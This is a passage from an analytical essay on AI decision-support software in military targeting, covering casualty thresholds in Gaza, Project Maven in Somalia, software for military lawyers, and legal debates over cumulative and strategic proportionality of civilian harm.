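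This is a sound description of how an allowance can lawfully work. Lattimer, who is very critical of Israel's strikes, also stresses that cut-off values are rules of engagement and not statements of the law. Similarly, the French military's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), calls its estimation method "a decision-support tool, rather than a restrictive framework". On this reading, a colonel with an allowance of 20 has the authority to consider the strike on the guard, but must then refuse it.

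+972 Magazine's sources say that the army skipped this second step for junior targets. They describe a fixed allowance for civilian deaths that applied whatever the target's rank or importance, and say no one examined whether his death was worth the expected harm. A. said that "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist". The army denied this.

The international lawyer Jessica Dorsey offers a reason why a threshold might come to be treated as permission even if nobody intended it. She starts from the point that proportionality is a judgment without a formula. She then traces a long American habit of turning such judgments into numbers, starting with the Vietnam War, when the US military scored villages on how far it had pacified them. She argues that this habit encourages people to neglect whatever they cannot count.

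An allowance acts as an anchor, psychologists' term for a first number that biases later judgments towards it. An officer who has been told that 20 deaths are within his authority may come to see 18 as ordinary and stop looking for ways to reduce them. Dorsey accepts that the cut-off values were meant to make officers refer hard cases to their superiors, but thinks they also shaped what officers regarded as acceptable. She thinks software strengthens the effect because it produces estimates quickly and makes them look precise. If high numbers become routine, the accepted level of harm may gradually rise, and officers may also ask for less evidence about the target.

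Gersten's story partly supports Dorsey's argument. He remembers the number as a way to silence lawyers who questioned particular strikes, which is close to the displacement of judgment that Dorsey fears. But anchoring can also encourage restraint. If a limit of 20 makes 18 deaths seem ordinary, a limit of zero should make even one death seem exceptional, which would fit Woods's observation that lower values led to less harm. Dorsey's argument is therefore stronger against the high allowances reported in Gaza than against allowances in general. Without any number, commanders would still have to judge under pressure, and outsiders would find it harder to notice if commanders' standards had slipped.

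### Evidence that would settle it

The dispute concerns strikes below the threshold, so the most useful evidence would be the number of those strikes that officers refused as disproportionate. If the IDF's account is right, its records should show many refusals of strikes on junior fighters where the estimate was 10, 15 or 19 civilian deaths. Approved strikes on important targets should also have higher estimates, on average, than approved strikes on unimportant ones. If officers instead treated the threshold as permission to kill up to that many civilians, they would have refused almost no strikes below it, and estimates for approved strikes would range up to the threshold for junior fighters as well as for important targets.

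From 5 November 2023, strikes on low-ranking fighters who posed no imminent threat needed special permission if they endangered between 11 and 20 civilians. Mid-ranking officers had been able to approve such strikes the day before. The change offers another test of whether those officers had weighed each strike properly. If they had, senior officers reviewing similar cases should have approved a similar share. A sudden collapse in the approval rate would suggest that the earlier weighing had been weak, but it wouldn't prove it, because Israel was also short of guided bombs and under American pressure by then, and senior officers may have refused lawful strikes for policy reasons.

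B. provides a little evidence of this kind. He said that when the limit dropped to five it became very difficult to attack, because "if the whole family was home, we couldn't bomb it". The limit clearly affected which strikes went ahead. If it only determined who had to approve a strike, his unit could have referred the family's house to a higher commander. Perhaps it did, and the commander refused or took too long. But B. says the limit stopped the strikes, and does not mention anyone judging that killing a junior fighter did not justify killing his family.

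Researchers could test the anchoring effect more directly with an experiment. They would give officers the same file on a junior fighter in a house with 12 civilians, tell half the officers that their allowance is five and the other half that it is 20, and ask whether the expected harm is excessive. The allowance is irrelevant to that legal question, so any consistent difference between the groups would show how far the number had influenced their judgment.

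The records needed for the other tests probably exist. Target files for attacks on homes reportedly list the expected civilian deaths, and somebody must have recorded who approved each strike. The IDF could publish the estimates, the ranks of the approving officers and the refusals to approve strikes without naming targets or revealing how it found them.

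## The argument that software allows more scrutiny of each target

Supporters of AI decision support argue that it lets people examine each target more closely. An analyst working by hand has to search several databases for the intercepts, pictures and reports about one building, and may miss some of them. Software can gather them in seconds and leave the analyst more time to judge what they mean. The argument claims both that the file on each target improves and that people spend longer examining it. Either can be true without the other. For example, a commander may receive an excellent file but spend only a minute looking at it.

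### A better file

Schmitt makes the fullest case in Articles of War. An army like Israel's collects more intelligence than its analysts can sort through, and he writes that overlooked or misrouted intelligence can contribute significantly to targeting errors. A program that compares all the sources at once is less likely to leave something out. It can also update a file faster than a person, so an attack is less likely to be based on old data.

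In the case of the house with the cellar, suppose a drone filmed the men clearing out the rockets, but the drone unit stored the film under its mission name. A program that matches coordinates would find the film, but an analyst searching by address would not. The film could save the family, because even careful study of the older pictures wouldn't show that the rockets were gone.

Software could help even more with targets that have been stored in a target bank. The US Law of War Manual suggests reviewing approved targets at reasonable intervals and comparing their locations with lists of protected sites. At five minutes each, checking 5,000 stored targets by hand would take about 417 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 35 people. A program could compare all 5,000 with new intelligence every night and send staff only those where something had changed.

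The IDF makes a similar case for its own programs. It says analysts often need a lot of intelligence to establish that a target is valid, because Hamas has tens of thousands of militants and hides its military assets among civilians. According to the IDF, Gospel and Lavender direct analysts to the most recent relevant sources and reduce the risk of error. It also says such technology lets people concentrate on assessment, verification and decisions. Defenders of the Israeli system add that legal advisers later check the facts as well as the law.

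More detail also helps attackers take precautions. Schmitt gives the example of knowing which part of a building an armed group is using. Planners who know only that a block of flats contains a command post may decide to destroy the block. If they know the post is in two rooms on the top floor, a small missile may be enough.

But the IDF also states that the programs produce only intelligence that an analyst could obtain without them. They can therefore help when the army already has the right information but nobody has connected it to the target, though not when nobody has looked at the house for a month. They might have helped in Minab, where an analyst's identification of the school reportedly never reached the people who needed it.

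In response to the objection that the programs narrow what the analyst sees, Schmitt argues that they remove information that seems irrelevant, so the analyst can pay more attention to the rest. What counts as relevant depends on the question. A program like Gospel, which looks for military links, might leave out a family of six upstairs because they have no bearing on whether there are rockets in the cellar. The planners would still need to know about the family. Schmitt accepts that the benefit depends on how reliable the process behind the output is. Outsiders don't know how Gospel treats evidence that a building is civilian.

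Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a demonstration of Palantir's Collateral Concern Check, a tool that looks for civilians near a proposed target by searching data sources for schools, hospitals, homes and similar places. The search always includes the No Strike List, a worldwide list of protected civilian sites. Because that list can be out of date, users can add other sources, such as phone locations or recent photographs. They also decide how far around the target to search and how often staff must run the check. A related program can scan videos, social media posts and aid workers' reports for signs of civilians, which a targeting officer then confirms or rejects.

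A search that included public maps might have revealed the school in Minab, but a search limited to a list that omitted the school would have been falsely reassuring.

Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, told the magazine that AI could help armies improve their record. She also saw a tension between its speed and the need to look thoroughly at who lives around a target. Deptula, the retired general who thought a casualty allowance of zero too strict, embraces these tools but would not use them against a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, in which he expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. He argues that an invasion fleet or a deeply buried command post has few civilians around it. That is reasonable for those two targets, but the school in Minab stood beside a naval base, and a large war would involve many naval bases.

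### Whether attackers must use the software

If software improves verification, an army that has it but doesn't use it may be breaking the law. Schmitt calls it "at least arguable" that failing to use programs like Gospel would, in certain circumstances, violate the duty to take feasible precautions.

Megan Ezekannagha, a field artillery officer in the Texas Army National Guard, discusses attacks on enemy artillery in the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026). Ezekannagha argues that using AI can itself be a feasible precaution, for example when it gives a commander a clearer picture of the area. The law does not require any particular technology, but the US Manual requires commanders to assess the available information in good faith, and software changes what information is available. Ezekannagha concludes that commanders who have these systems must learn how they work and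 build them into their procedures to meet the good-faith rule.

The argument is persuasive when analysts already have the tool, since running a query takes seconds. It is weaker as a reason to require an army to buy such software, because article 57 concerns what the people planning an attack can do with the means they have. The argument also assumes that the tool makes verification more accurate, which a commander can't know without a measured error rate.

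Such a duty would also demand more of the armies that use the software. Ezekannagha argues that more refined checks become feasible when planners use Maven to prepare an attack in advance, and that the law expects more of these planners than of gunners under fire. An army that praises its software for saving time therefore can't blame a brief check on a lack of time, unless it can explain how it used the time it saved.

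Ezekannagha also suggests that commanders may lawfully delegate more decisions because their subordinates now have better information. A junior officer with a better file on the target could then decide alone on a strike that a senior officer would previously have had to approve.

### What happens to the saved time

Suppose each target takes four staff hours, three to gather the intelligence and one to review it, and software cuts the gathering to half an hour. If the number of staff and targets stays the same, reviewers can spend 3.5 hours on each target instead of one. But commanders can also use the saved time to get more targets from the same staff:

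hours of review per target = 4 ÷ (new volume ÷ old volume) − 0.5

| Volume compared with before | Staff hours per target | Hours left for review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same | 4 | 3.5 |
| 2 times | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2.7 times | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 times | 1 | 0.5 |
| 8 times | 0.5 | 0 |

If the army produces twice as many targets as before, staff can still review each one for longer. At about 2.7 times the old volume, review time falls back to the original hour. At four times, it is half what it was before the software arrived, and at eight times, staff spend all their time gathering information and have none left for review. The software works equally well in each case, so whether review gets longer depends on how many targets commanders demand.

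A large increase in the number of targets does not by itself show that each one gets less scrutiny, because software may have sped up a very slow search. By Mimran's lower estimate, a target once took 60 officer-days. If 59 of those days went on gathering information and one on review, and software cut the gathering to a day, the same officers could handle 30 times as many targets and still review each for a full day.

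The example also assumes that analysts learn nothing while they gather information. Stewart and Hinds argue that the claim about saved time oversimplifies targeting, because extra time is useful throughout the process and not only at the final decision. An analyst who spends three hours collecting pictures of a street may notice that people queue outside a bakery every morning. At 2.7 times the old volume, the formal review still lasts an hour, but total staff time per target drops from four hours to an hour and a half. This matters a lot if analysts spent the lost time reading, but little if they spent most of it waiting for slow databases.

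Waiting can also produce better options. Houston Cantwell, a retired US general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine about flying an F-16 over Afghanistan one night in 2010. A US convoy came under fire from buildings in a town, and the rules allowed him to bomb them, but he and his wingman held back because they feared killing civilians. A better-suited gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions. Cantwell could wait because the enemy fire didn't seem to be killing anyone. Software can't shorten this kind of wait, and a commander with a long list of other targets has more reason not to wait.

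Time saved in one office may also leave another with more work. Suppose a lawyer reviews 36 files in a 12-hour day, at 20 minutes each. If software lets analysts send 96 files a day and still have an hour to review each one, the lawyer has only seven and a half minutes per file. A lawyer can read a well-organised file faster, but still has to consider whether using a smaller bomb or attacking later would spare the neighbours.

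### Software for military lawyers

Software might also ease the lawyers' workload. The US Air Force JAG Corps' 2019 article *Autonomous Weapons Need Autonomous Lawyers*, published in a journal for Air Force lawyers, predicts that human legal advisers will struggle to keep up with digital decision-making and calls for the timely adoption of AI.

VISIMO (2022), a Pittsburgh company, announced an Air Force contract to develop, with West Point, a software assistant for military lawyers. The software would use language processing and computer vision to help them analyse targeting packages, the files on proposed targets. Its main purpose was to speed up the largely manual legal review, which VISIMO described as a bottleneck that endangers US troops. Schmitt was among the legal experts advising on the project. The contract covered only a first phase, and the company was still looking for partners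 for the second.

VISIMO also proposed a version for public defenders in civilian courts. It cited a finding that defenders typically spend less than six minutes on a case when the client pleads guilty and is sentenced at the first appearance. A program that highlights the important facts would make that time more useful, but it would not give a defender with the same caseload more time for each case.

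A summary of the evidence that a house contains rockets would mainly help a lawyer agree faster. A program could instead help the lawyer object by listing what is missing from the file, such as a picture taken since March, a second source for the van or any sign that planners considered giving a warning. It is unclear from VISIMO's announcement which kind of help its tool would give.

A lawyer would also have to check the program's legal reasoning. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested language models on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the US military's ethics regulation. It measured how accurately the models answered and when they refused, and found critical gaps. Newer models may do better, but checking their answers takes up some of the time the software saves.

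The Air Force has also sought AI that would cut processing delays in its legal work by 50 to 70 percent. Its examples include contract oversight and support for civilian agencies, so the figure is not evidence that software can speed up target review by that much.

Other army lawyers are preparing for wars in which no lawyer sees the file. Smith, in *Empowering Army Leaders*, proposes training US commanders so that a target can pass from the sensor to the shooter without going through a lawyer at a command post. Smith expects command posts to be in danger and communications to be unreliable in a large war, and notes that lawyers are already rarely present in the small forward posts that control much of a brigade's fighting. Smith would keep legal advisers and intends the proposal for times when their advice is unavailable. Software could still give the commander a better file in such a war,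 but the argument that it gives lawyers more to work with would no longer apply.

### Maven in Somalia

Most of the case that the software improves compliance rests on how it should work. Schmitt writes that Gospel and Lavender should make identification more reliable "in principle", if the army follows reasonable procedures. Schmitt, the IDF and Palantir's engineers do not cite a campaign in which civilian harm fell after an army introduced such a tool. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue that claims of better compliance fit poorly with the evidence from recent conflicts.

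CNA, a US research organisation, has identified problems that software might solve. For *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), it reviewed thousands of incidents, including ones in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen, to find out what had led to civilian harm. In one incident, a pilot associated a threat with the wrong location and attacked civilians and friendly troops. A program that compares the reported position of a threat with the known positions of friendly forces might catch such a mistake. The review is evidence that such tools are needed, but it does not show that they work.

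In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis of what happened when Maven arrived in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) dates the arrival to December 2017, based on the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The first three rows below give the results, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row is derived from them.

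| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old average of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths came from a rise in that average, which is more relevant to how well people examined each target. The average should have fallen if Maven had led to better scrutiny and nothing else had changed, but it rose by about a third.

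The numbers are too small to support much more than that. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. Chance alone could easily produce a difference this large even if the risk per strike was the same in both periods. A few very deadly strikes could also raise the average number of deaths.

Other changes could also explain the increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed, but the administration loosened those rules. It also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military began to use private contractors more. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and that it is nearly impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases because the Pentagon rarely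 discloses which strikes used it.

The comparison also concerns an early version of Maven, which mainly detected objects in video. According to Manson, the first models detected fewer than 30 percent of objects in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10 percent, though these figures may not apply to Somalia, where much of the training footage came from. An evaluation of that version provides little evidence about a program that searches a dozen databases for the latest intelligence on a building. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the published reply contains no figures.

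Shabibi is therefore right that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm in Somalia. The data also do not show that Maven increased harm, and they cannot rule out that it prevented some deaths while looser rules caused more.

Shabibi also describes a strike on a vehicle that Maven detected and human observers had overlooked. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was directed at the compound, but Maven detected the vehicle about 300 metres away, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

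If Barakat's account is right, the strike shows that software can help a commander find more possible targets without adding to what he knows about each one. Maven alerted the commander to a vehicle that might otherwise have passed unnoticed, but somebody still had to find out who the men in it were.

### Records that would show whether scrutiny rose

An army could test both claims by comparing its target files from before and after it introduced the software. If the files improved, the newest picture of each target should be more recent at the time of approval, more independent sources should support the target's status, and more files should record who lives in the building. To test whether people spend more time on scrutiny, the army would need records of the hours that analysts, planners and lawyers worked on each target, with time spent gathering information separated from time spent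 reviewing it. If gathering fell from three hours to half an hour and review stayed at an hour, the army did not use the saved time for closer scrutiny.

Recorded review hours alone can mislead, because a reviewer may leave a file open without reading it. The army should also count how often reviewers sent a file back with questions, postponed a strike, chose a smaller weapon or rejected the target. A careful reviewer will find less to correct if the software has already removed doubtful targets, so the army would still need to test reviewers with files that contain known mistakes.

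The Somali comparison could not separate the effect of the software from that of the looser rules. An army could do this by introducing the software gradually. Suppose half of its targeting cells get a program in spring and the other half in autumn, while all follow the same rules of engagement. Any difference between the two groups during the summer in review time, corrections or civilian harm is then more likely to come from the program, especially if the army chose at random which cells got it first.

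To do this, the army must record which software contributed to each strike. In March 2026, a US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes (Airwars, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026). Yet three months later, the military's digital chief swore that Maven had helped it attack 2,000 targets in 96 hours. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) lists questions for Pentagon officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. Congress could also require a record of the software that contributed to every strike.

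The record should also include what happened after the strike. Ezekannagha notes that Maven can return damage assessments to the planners, so that they learn from one attack before the next. If those assessments included civilian deaths, an army could compare expected and actual harm for every file, and see whether the files its staff had studied longer had more accurate estimates.

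## Civilian harm added up across many attacks

Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes, each expected to kill three civilians, and each time an officer rightly judges that three deaths would not be excessive for the advantage that strike offers. The army should expect to kill 3,000 civilians in total. The proportionality rule doesn't require anyone to ask whether 3,000 deaths are too many for what the campaign will achieve, because it applies to each attack separately. With 2,000 such strikes, the expected toll would be 6,000, and every attack could still be lawful.

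An army that finds targets slowly may take months to carry out 1,000 strikes. At Israel's early rate in Gaza of about 430 targets a day, it would take less than two and a half days. Lawyers disagree about whether the law requires campaign-level proportionality, which means weighing total civilian harm against the aims of a campaign, but the usual view is that it doesn't.

Officers who judge each strike separately can also count the same advantage several times. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 strikes hit the crews and stores of one rocket unit, and the officer approving each strike weighs three civilian deaths against preventing a barrage that the unit is preparing. The army can prevent that barrage only once, so the 20 strikes together kill 60 civilians for the advantage that each officer weighed against three deaths. An officer who knew that 15 of the strikes had already gone ahead would see that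 little of the unit was left. But if 20 officers approve the strikes on the same afternoon, they may all be unaware of the other strikes.

### What counts as one attack

The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence, but it does not specify how many bombs, hours or targets make up one attack. Gillard, in *Some Reflections on the “Incidental Harm” Side of Proportionality Assessments*, reports agreement only that an attack is neither a single strike nor a whole military campaign. At least ten states, including Britain, Germany and Italy, declared when they ratified the Protocol that they would judge the advantage from an attack "considered as a whole".

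A state might want to judge several strikes as one attack when their military value depends on all of them succeeding. Suppose an enemy brigade can be trapped only if all four bridges over a river are down, and each strike would kill five civilians. Judged separately, the first three strikes gain almost nothing, because the brigade can still cross elsewhere, so five deaths each would probably be excessive. The fourth also kills five civilians but is easy to justify, because it traps the brigade. Judged as one attack, the four strikes trap the brigade and kill 20 civilians.

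Assessing the strikes together can change the verdict on each one. If a reasonable commander would accept 20 civilian deaths to trap the brigade, all four strikes are permitted, including three that would fail if assessed alone. If he would accept 15 but not 20, the whole plan is ruled out, including the fourth strike, which would have passed alone.

Gillard insists on measuring harm on the same scale as advantage. A commander may not credit each strike with trapping the brigade and then count only the five people who die at that bridge. Similarly, if an attacker counts it as an advantage that unexploded bomblets from cluster munitions may keep enemy troops out of an area for months, the attacker must also count the civilians whom the bomblets are likely to injure in those months.

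The Rome Statute refers to the "overall" military advantage, which suggests a fairly wide unit of assessment. A footnote in the court's Elements of Crimes, which set out what prosecutors must prove, explains that the advantage may arise at a different time or place from the attack, as it does with the bridges, but must be foreseeable to the attacker. This falls some way short of letting a commander count victory in the whole war as part of the advantage.

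An attacker might prefer to have its whole campaign judged as one attack, because careful strikes would then in effect offset reckless ones. A government that values victory highly can find almost any amount of civilian harm acceptable, and a strike that kills 100 people to destroy a warehouse would be hidden in a total of 3,000 deaths.

There is no agreed test for cases between the extremes. A sensible test would group strikes that produce the military advantage only in combination. It would group the strikes on the bridges, but mostly not 1,000 strikes on the homes of junior fighters, because killing one man yields the same small gain whether or not the army kills the next. The proportionality rule is therefore least able to account for total civilian harm where software adds long lists of minor targets.

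### Kupreškić and the NATO review

In January 2000, trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal wrote in *Kupreškić* that when repeated attacks mostly fall in "the grey area between indisputable legality and unlawfulness", it "might be warranted" to conclude that their cumulative effect is contrary to international law. The case concerned the massacre of Bosnian Muslims in the village of Ahmići, so the judges did not need this point to decide it. Diamond and van Benthem (2026) quote the passage in *Protections against cumulative mental harm under international humanitarian law*.

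The judges relied on the Martens Clause, an old treaty provision that refers to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. They thought that where the rules on precautions are imprecise, the rules should be read in light of these principles to give attackers less discretion and civilians more protection.

The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia argued in ICTY's *Final Report to the Prosecutor*, published in June 2000, that if individual attacks on military objectives are lawful, "the mere cumulation of such instances" cannot in itself amount to a crime. The committee took the judges to mean weighing all civilian victims against the goals of the campaign, and found it unclear how anyone would do this.

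Antonio Cassese, who had presided over the *Kupreškić* trial, told a conference in Geneva that month that he completely disagreed with the committee's legal arguments. The two texts conflict less than his criticism suggests, because the judges were discussing whether doubtful attacks complied with the law, while the committee was discussing whether lawful attacks added up to a crime.

Doubts about individual strikes can add up. If investigators conclude that each of 100 strikes has a 30 percent chance of having been unlawful, they could not convict anyone for a particular strike, but they should expect about 30 of the 100 to have broken the law. That is good reason to find fault with the army's procedures. This reasoning doesn't apply to the 1,000 strikes in the first example, where every judgment was right.

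The committee also compared the number of NATO attacks and bombs with the total number of civilian deaths, estimated at 500, and saw no sign in those figures of a campaign aimed at causing heavy civilian casualties. If a low total can count in an attacker's favour, a high one should at least prompt closer examination of the individual strikes.

### A test for the whole war

Lubell and Cohen (2020), in *Strategic Proportionality*, propose a rule that would require the leaders of each party to a war to keep asking whether the overall harm they expect outweighs the legitimate strategic aims they hope to achieve. The rule would apply in every armed conflict, including civil wars, until the fighting stopped, regardless of who started it.

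The law on resorting to force, which determines when a state may go to war, already has a proportionality test that looks beyond the individual attack. It requires a state acting in self-defence to use only necessary and proportionate force. Lubell and Cohen doubt that this test can deal with a rising civilian toll. Many lawyers apply it only to the initial decision to use force, and it was designed for wars between states. In a standard textbook, Yoram Dinstein writes that once war is raging, a state defending itself may go on to destroy the enemy's army "regardless of the condition of proportionality".

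Lawyers also tend to confuse the two halves of the test, necessity and proportionality. When they assess proportionality, they ask whether a state used more force than it needed, which is a question about necessity. Lubell and Cohen imagine a police officer who can stop a driver for a traffic offence only by shooting him. Shooting is then necessary but grossly disproportionate. In the same way, a campaign might need every one of its 1,000 strikes and still kill too many people.

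| Test | What the harm is weighed against | Who judges | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportionality in attack | The concrete and direct advantage of that attack | Those who plan or decide on it | Before and during each attack |
| Proportionality in resorting to force | Usually the aim of self-defence | The government | At the start, on the traditional view |
| Strategic proportionality | The legitimate strategic aims of the war | The high command and political leaders | Throughout the war |

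Lubell and Cohen would make leaders, not soldiers or field commanders, responsible for the strategic judgment. Leaders would make it at the meetings they already hold during a war, and when they approve a new weapon, a new targeting policy or a target bank. Someone can then multiply the civilian harm expected from one strike by the number of strikes, which no officer does when approving a single strike.

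Lavender reportedly listed 37,000 names at its peak, and the army reportedly allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter. If the army had attacked every name at the full allowance, 740,000 civilians would have died, about a third of Gaza's population. Nobody suggests that the army planned this, and the actual toll was far lower. But an average of one civilian death for each name would still mean 37,000 civilian deaths, and a leader asked to approve such a list could easily calculate that total.

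The proposal has weak support as existing law. Lubell and Cohen call it "at least" *lex ferenda*, meaning law as it ought to become. As evidence of state practice, they point out that states often end wars without winning them, as the United States did in Vietnam and Israel did in southern Lebanon in 2000. But leaders also withdraw because their own soldiers are dying or because voters no longer support the war. Custom also requires states to act from a sense of legal duty, which Lubell and Cohen admit is harder to prove. They rely on official statements that called the force used in a war "disproportionate", such as the European Union's criticism of Israel in Lebanon in 2006, but those statements may have referred to particular attacks rather than the whole war.

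Israel has taken the opposite position on Gaza. According to Lubell and Cohen, it argues that if it can justify the civilian casualties in each operation, the law of armed conflict does not require it to assess the total.

One practical objection is that leaders define their own strategic aims, and "destroying Hamas" or "ending the nuclear threat" can make an enormous toll seem worthwhile. Another is that an armed group that expects its enemy to stop at a certain number of civilian deaths gains a reason to fight from crowded places. Lubell and Cohen do not claim that judges could easily enforce the rule. They reply that the proportionality test for individual attacks is also subjective but still rules out extreme cases, and that every attack would have to pass that test whatever the strategic aims.

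It is harder to decide whether past deaths should count. Suppose leaders would accept up to 8,000 civilian deaths to achieve their aim and expect 5,000. After a year 10,000 have died, and finishing the war would probably kill another 500. Counting past deaths would require the leaders to stop, even though they could probably achieve their aim with 500 more deaths. If only future deaths count, they may continue, and may do so again next year when the estimate of 500 turns out to be too low, so the total would never require them to stop. Lubell and Cohen write of harm "anticipated" but also of reviewing the conflict's overall effects against the objectives gained, which allows both readings.

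Lubell now leads a research team on the subject that includes Cohen. British and American public research funders are paying for the work, according to Duke Law's *Revkin and research team awarded £1.5 million for research on civilian harm*. According to Georgetown Law, the team interviews current and former senior decision-makers in the United States, Britain and Israel to find out whether they consider cumulative harm without a formal duty to do so. It is also building a public database of state practice, which could supply some of the evidence missing from the 2020 article. The database will need careful reading, because Georgetown presents it as part of an effort "to build the case" for considering such harm. Cases where leaders saw the total rise and continued anyway would be just as informative.

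### What the existing rules can do

Diamond and van Benthem look to existing law for protection from mental harm, which seldom has a single cause. A child who develops post-traumatic stress disorder may have lived through months of bombing, left home twice and gone hungry, and nobody could attribute her illness to one bomb. Diamond and van Benthem would include severe conditions such as hers in the proportionality assessment but leave out ordinary wartime fear.

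Their most useful argument concerns the duty in article 57(1) to take "constant care" to spare civilians. The duty covers all military operations, including troop movements and evacuation orders as well as attacks. Some lawyers read the phrase as only an introduction to the detailed precautions that follow. Diamond and van Benthem answer that the Protocol uses the word "shall", that a treaty clause should have some effect of its own, and that the narrower reading would leave civilians unprotected from harm caused by operations other than attacks.

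If they are right, an army must be able to assess the cumulative effects of its operations and must use what it learns to reduce them. For the 1,000 strikes, somebody would have to track civilian deaths and injuries and look for a pattern. If most of the dead were at home at night, switching to daytime strikes might prevent many such deaths. The duty is to make reasonable efforts, so it sets no maximum for total civilian harm, and Diamond and van Benthem concede that armies have wide discretion over what is reasonable. An army with no system for assessing cumulative harm would find it hard to claim that it was taking constant care.

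In *International Law in Extremis* (2025), which considers both the law of armed conflict and the law on resorting to force, Lawrence Hill-Cawthorne of the University of Bristol argues that the law must take account of civilian harm across a whole conflict. Otherwise, he says, military necessity would erode humanitarian protection, and the law would excuse violence more than restrain it. He accepts that the opposite view does not plainly contradict the law. He mostly reasons from what would happen if that view prevailed, which gives better grounds for preferring his reading where the law is open to both than for concluding that states have accepted such a duty.

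Accumulated harm also matters in the ordinary proportionality assessment, because earlier attacks change how much harm the next one will do. Diamond and van Benthem argue that planners must consider how vulnerable a population has become, even if lawful attacks made it so. Suppose a strike would wound 12 people. Two of them might die if a nearby hospital is working, but six might die if earlier fighting has closed it.

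Some harm appears only after a certain number of attacks. A city with five electricity substations may need only two. Losing the first three then causes little trouble, but losing the fourth stops the pumps that clean the water, and people fall ill. Gillard treats disease from a failed water supply as harm that can count if it is reasonably foreseeable, although a longer chain of causes makes it harder to foresee. The planners of the fourth strike must therefore know about the other three. If one plan covered all four strikes from the start, the planners should have counted the disease before the first strike.

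### The limit of 500 a day

An Israeli military order of 8 October 2023, in force for a short time, allowed strikes on military targets in Gaza to "cumulatively endanger up to 500 civilians each day", as the New York Times put it in an investigation quoted by Common Dreams, a US news site. The limit covered people put at risk, not expected deaths.

The order was apparently meant to restrain the number of strikes. The previous day's order had let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 people per strike. At that level, 25 strikes would use up the daily limit of 500. To attack 430 targets within the limit, the military would have had to endanger little more than one civilian per target on average. Officers would have had a reason to choose empty buildings, or to attack crowded ones only for important targets.

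Schmitt worried that officers might treat the figure as a quota. This could easily happen in units whose superiors were demanding more targets. If the day's strikes had endangered 300 people by evening, an officer might think he was still allowed to endanger another 200.

The military dropped the limit two days later. The Nightly's *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, a Reuters report, describes both this change and the increase in the number of civilians officers could risk in a single strike. The allowance of 20 civilians per strike remained, so 430 strikes could in theory endanger 8,600 people in a day. The real figure must have been much lower, since many targets were not homes, but no rule capped the daily total.

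Even while it lasted, the limit did not test proportionality because, like the allowance for a single strike, it left out military advantage. Its accuracy also depended on the estimates for each building. Its main merit was that somebody had to keep a running total across all the officers who could approve strikes.

### When deaths keep exceeding the estimates

Total civilian deaths across many attacks can show that commanders should change their estimates for future attacks. The total cannot show that a past attack was unlawful, because legality depends on what commanders could reasonably have expected. Suppose planners estimated three deaths for each of 100 strikes, or 300 in all, and 480 people died. Actual deaths were 1.6 times the estimate. Unless the planners find a better explanation, they should raise a new estimate of three to 4.8, and an estimate of 12 to about 19. The higher estimate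 may make a strike disproportionate that would otherwise have been judged lawful.

If ten strikes kill 48 people instead of the expected 30, the gap could be bad luck, because one crowded house can account for it. Over 100 strikes, such accidents tend to even out. If the toll of a single strike has a standard deviation of six, the total should fall within about 120 of the expected 300 about 95% of the time. A total of 480 is well outside that range, so the method of estimating is probably at fault.

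An army that strikes many targets a day can therefore quickly discover that its method is faulty, provided it counts the dead. But if counting takes a week, an army making 400 such strikes a day would approve 2,800 more strikes using the old estimates and kill about 5,000 more people than it expected.

Estimates for approved strikes are likely to be too low even if the method is right on average. Suppose a strike on any of 200 houses would kill 12 civilians. The method estimates eight deaths for half the houses and 16 for the rest, so its average is correct. If officers can approve strikes with up to ten expected civilian deaths, they approve the 100 houses with estimates of eight. They expect 800 deaths and cause 1,200, because the limit selects the houses where the method underestimated deaths. The simplest way to detect this error is to compare total expected deaths with total actual deaths.

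A single correction for all strikes would be crude. If the excess deaths come from houses where officers relied on phone data for the sector, they should correct those estimates or stop using the method, and leave the other estimates unchanged. To find where the excess comes from, they need to know each strike's estimate, how it was made, and the result. Israeli reviews reportedly seldom counted the dead, so the military did not collect much of this information.

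Outside counts can fill part of the gap. Airwars counted 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times its count for any comparable period anywhere. Together, these strikes killed at least 2,040 people. If the military's own estimates for them added up to about 2,000, the method worked and officers knowingly accepted very high tolls, but if they added up to 400, the method was failing badly. The military could have made this comparison that autumn for the strikes it could match to its files.

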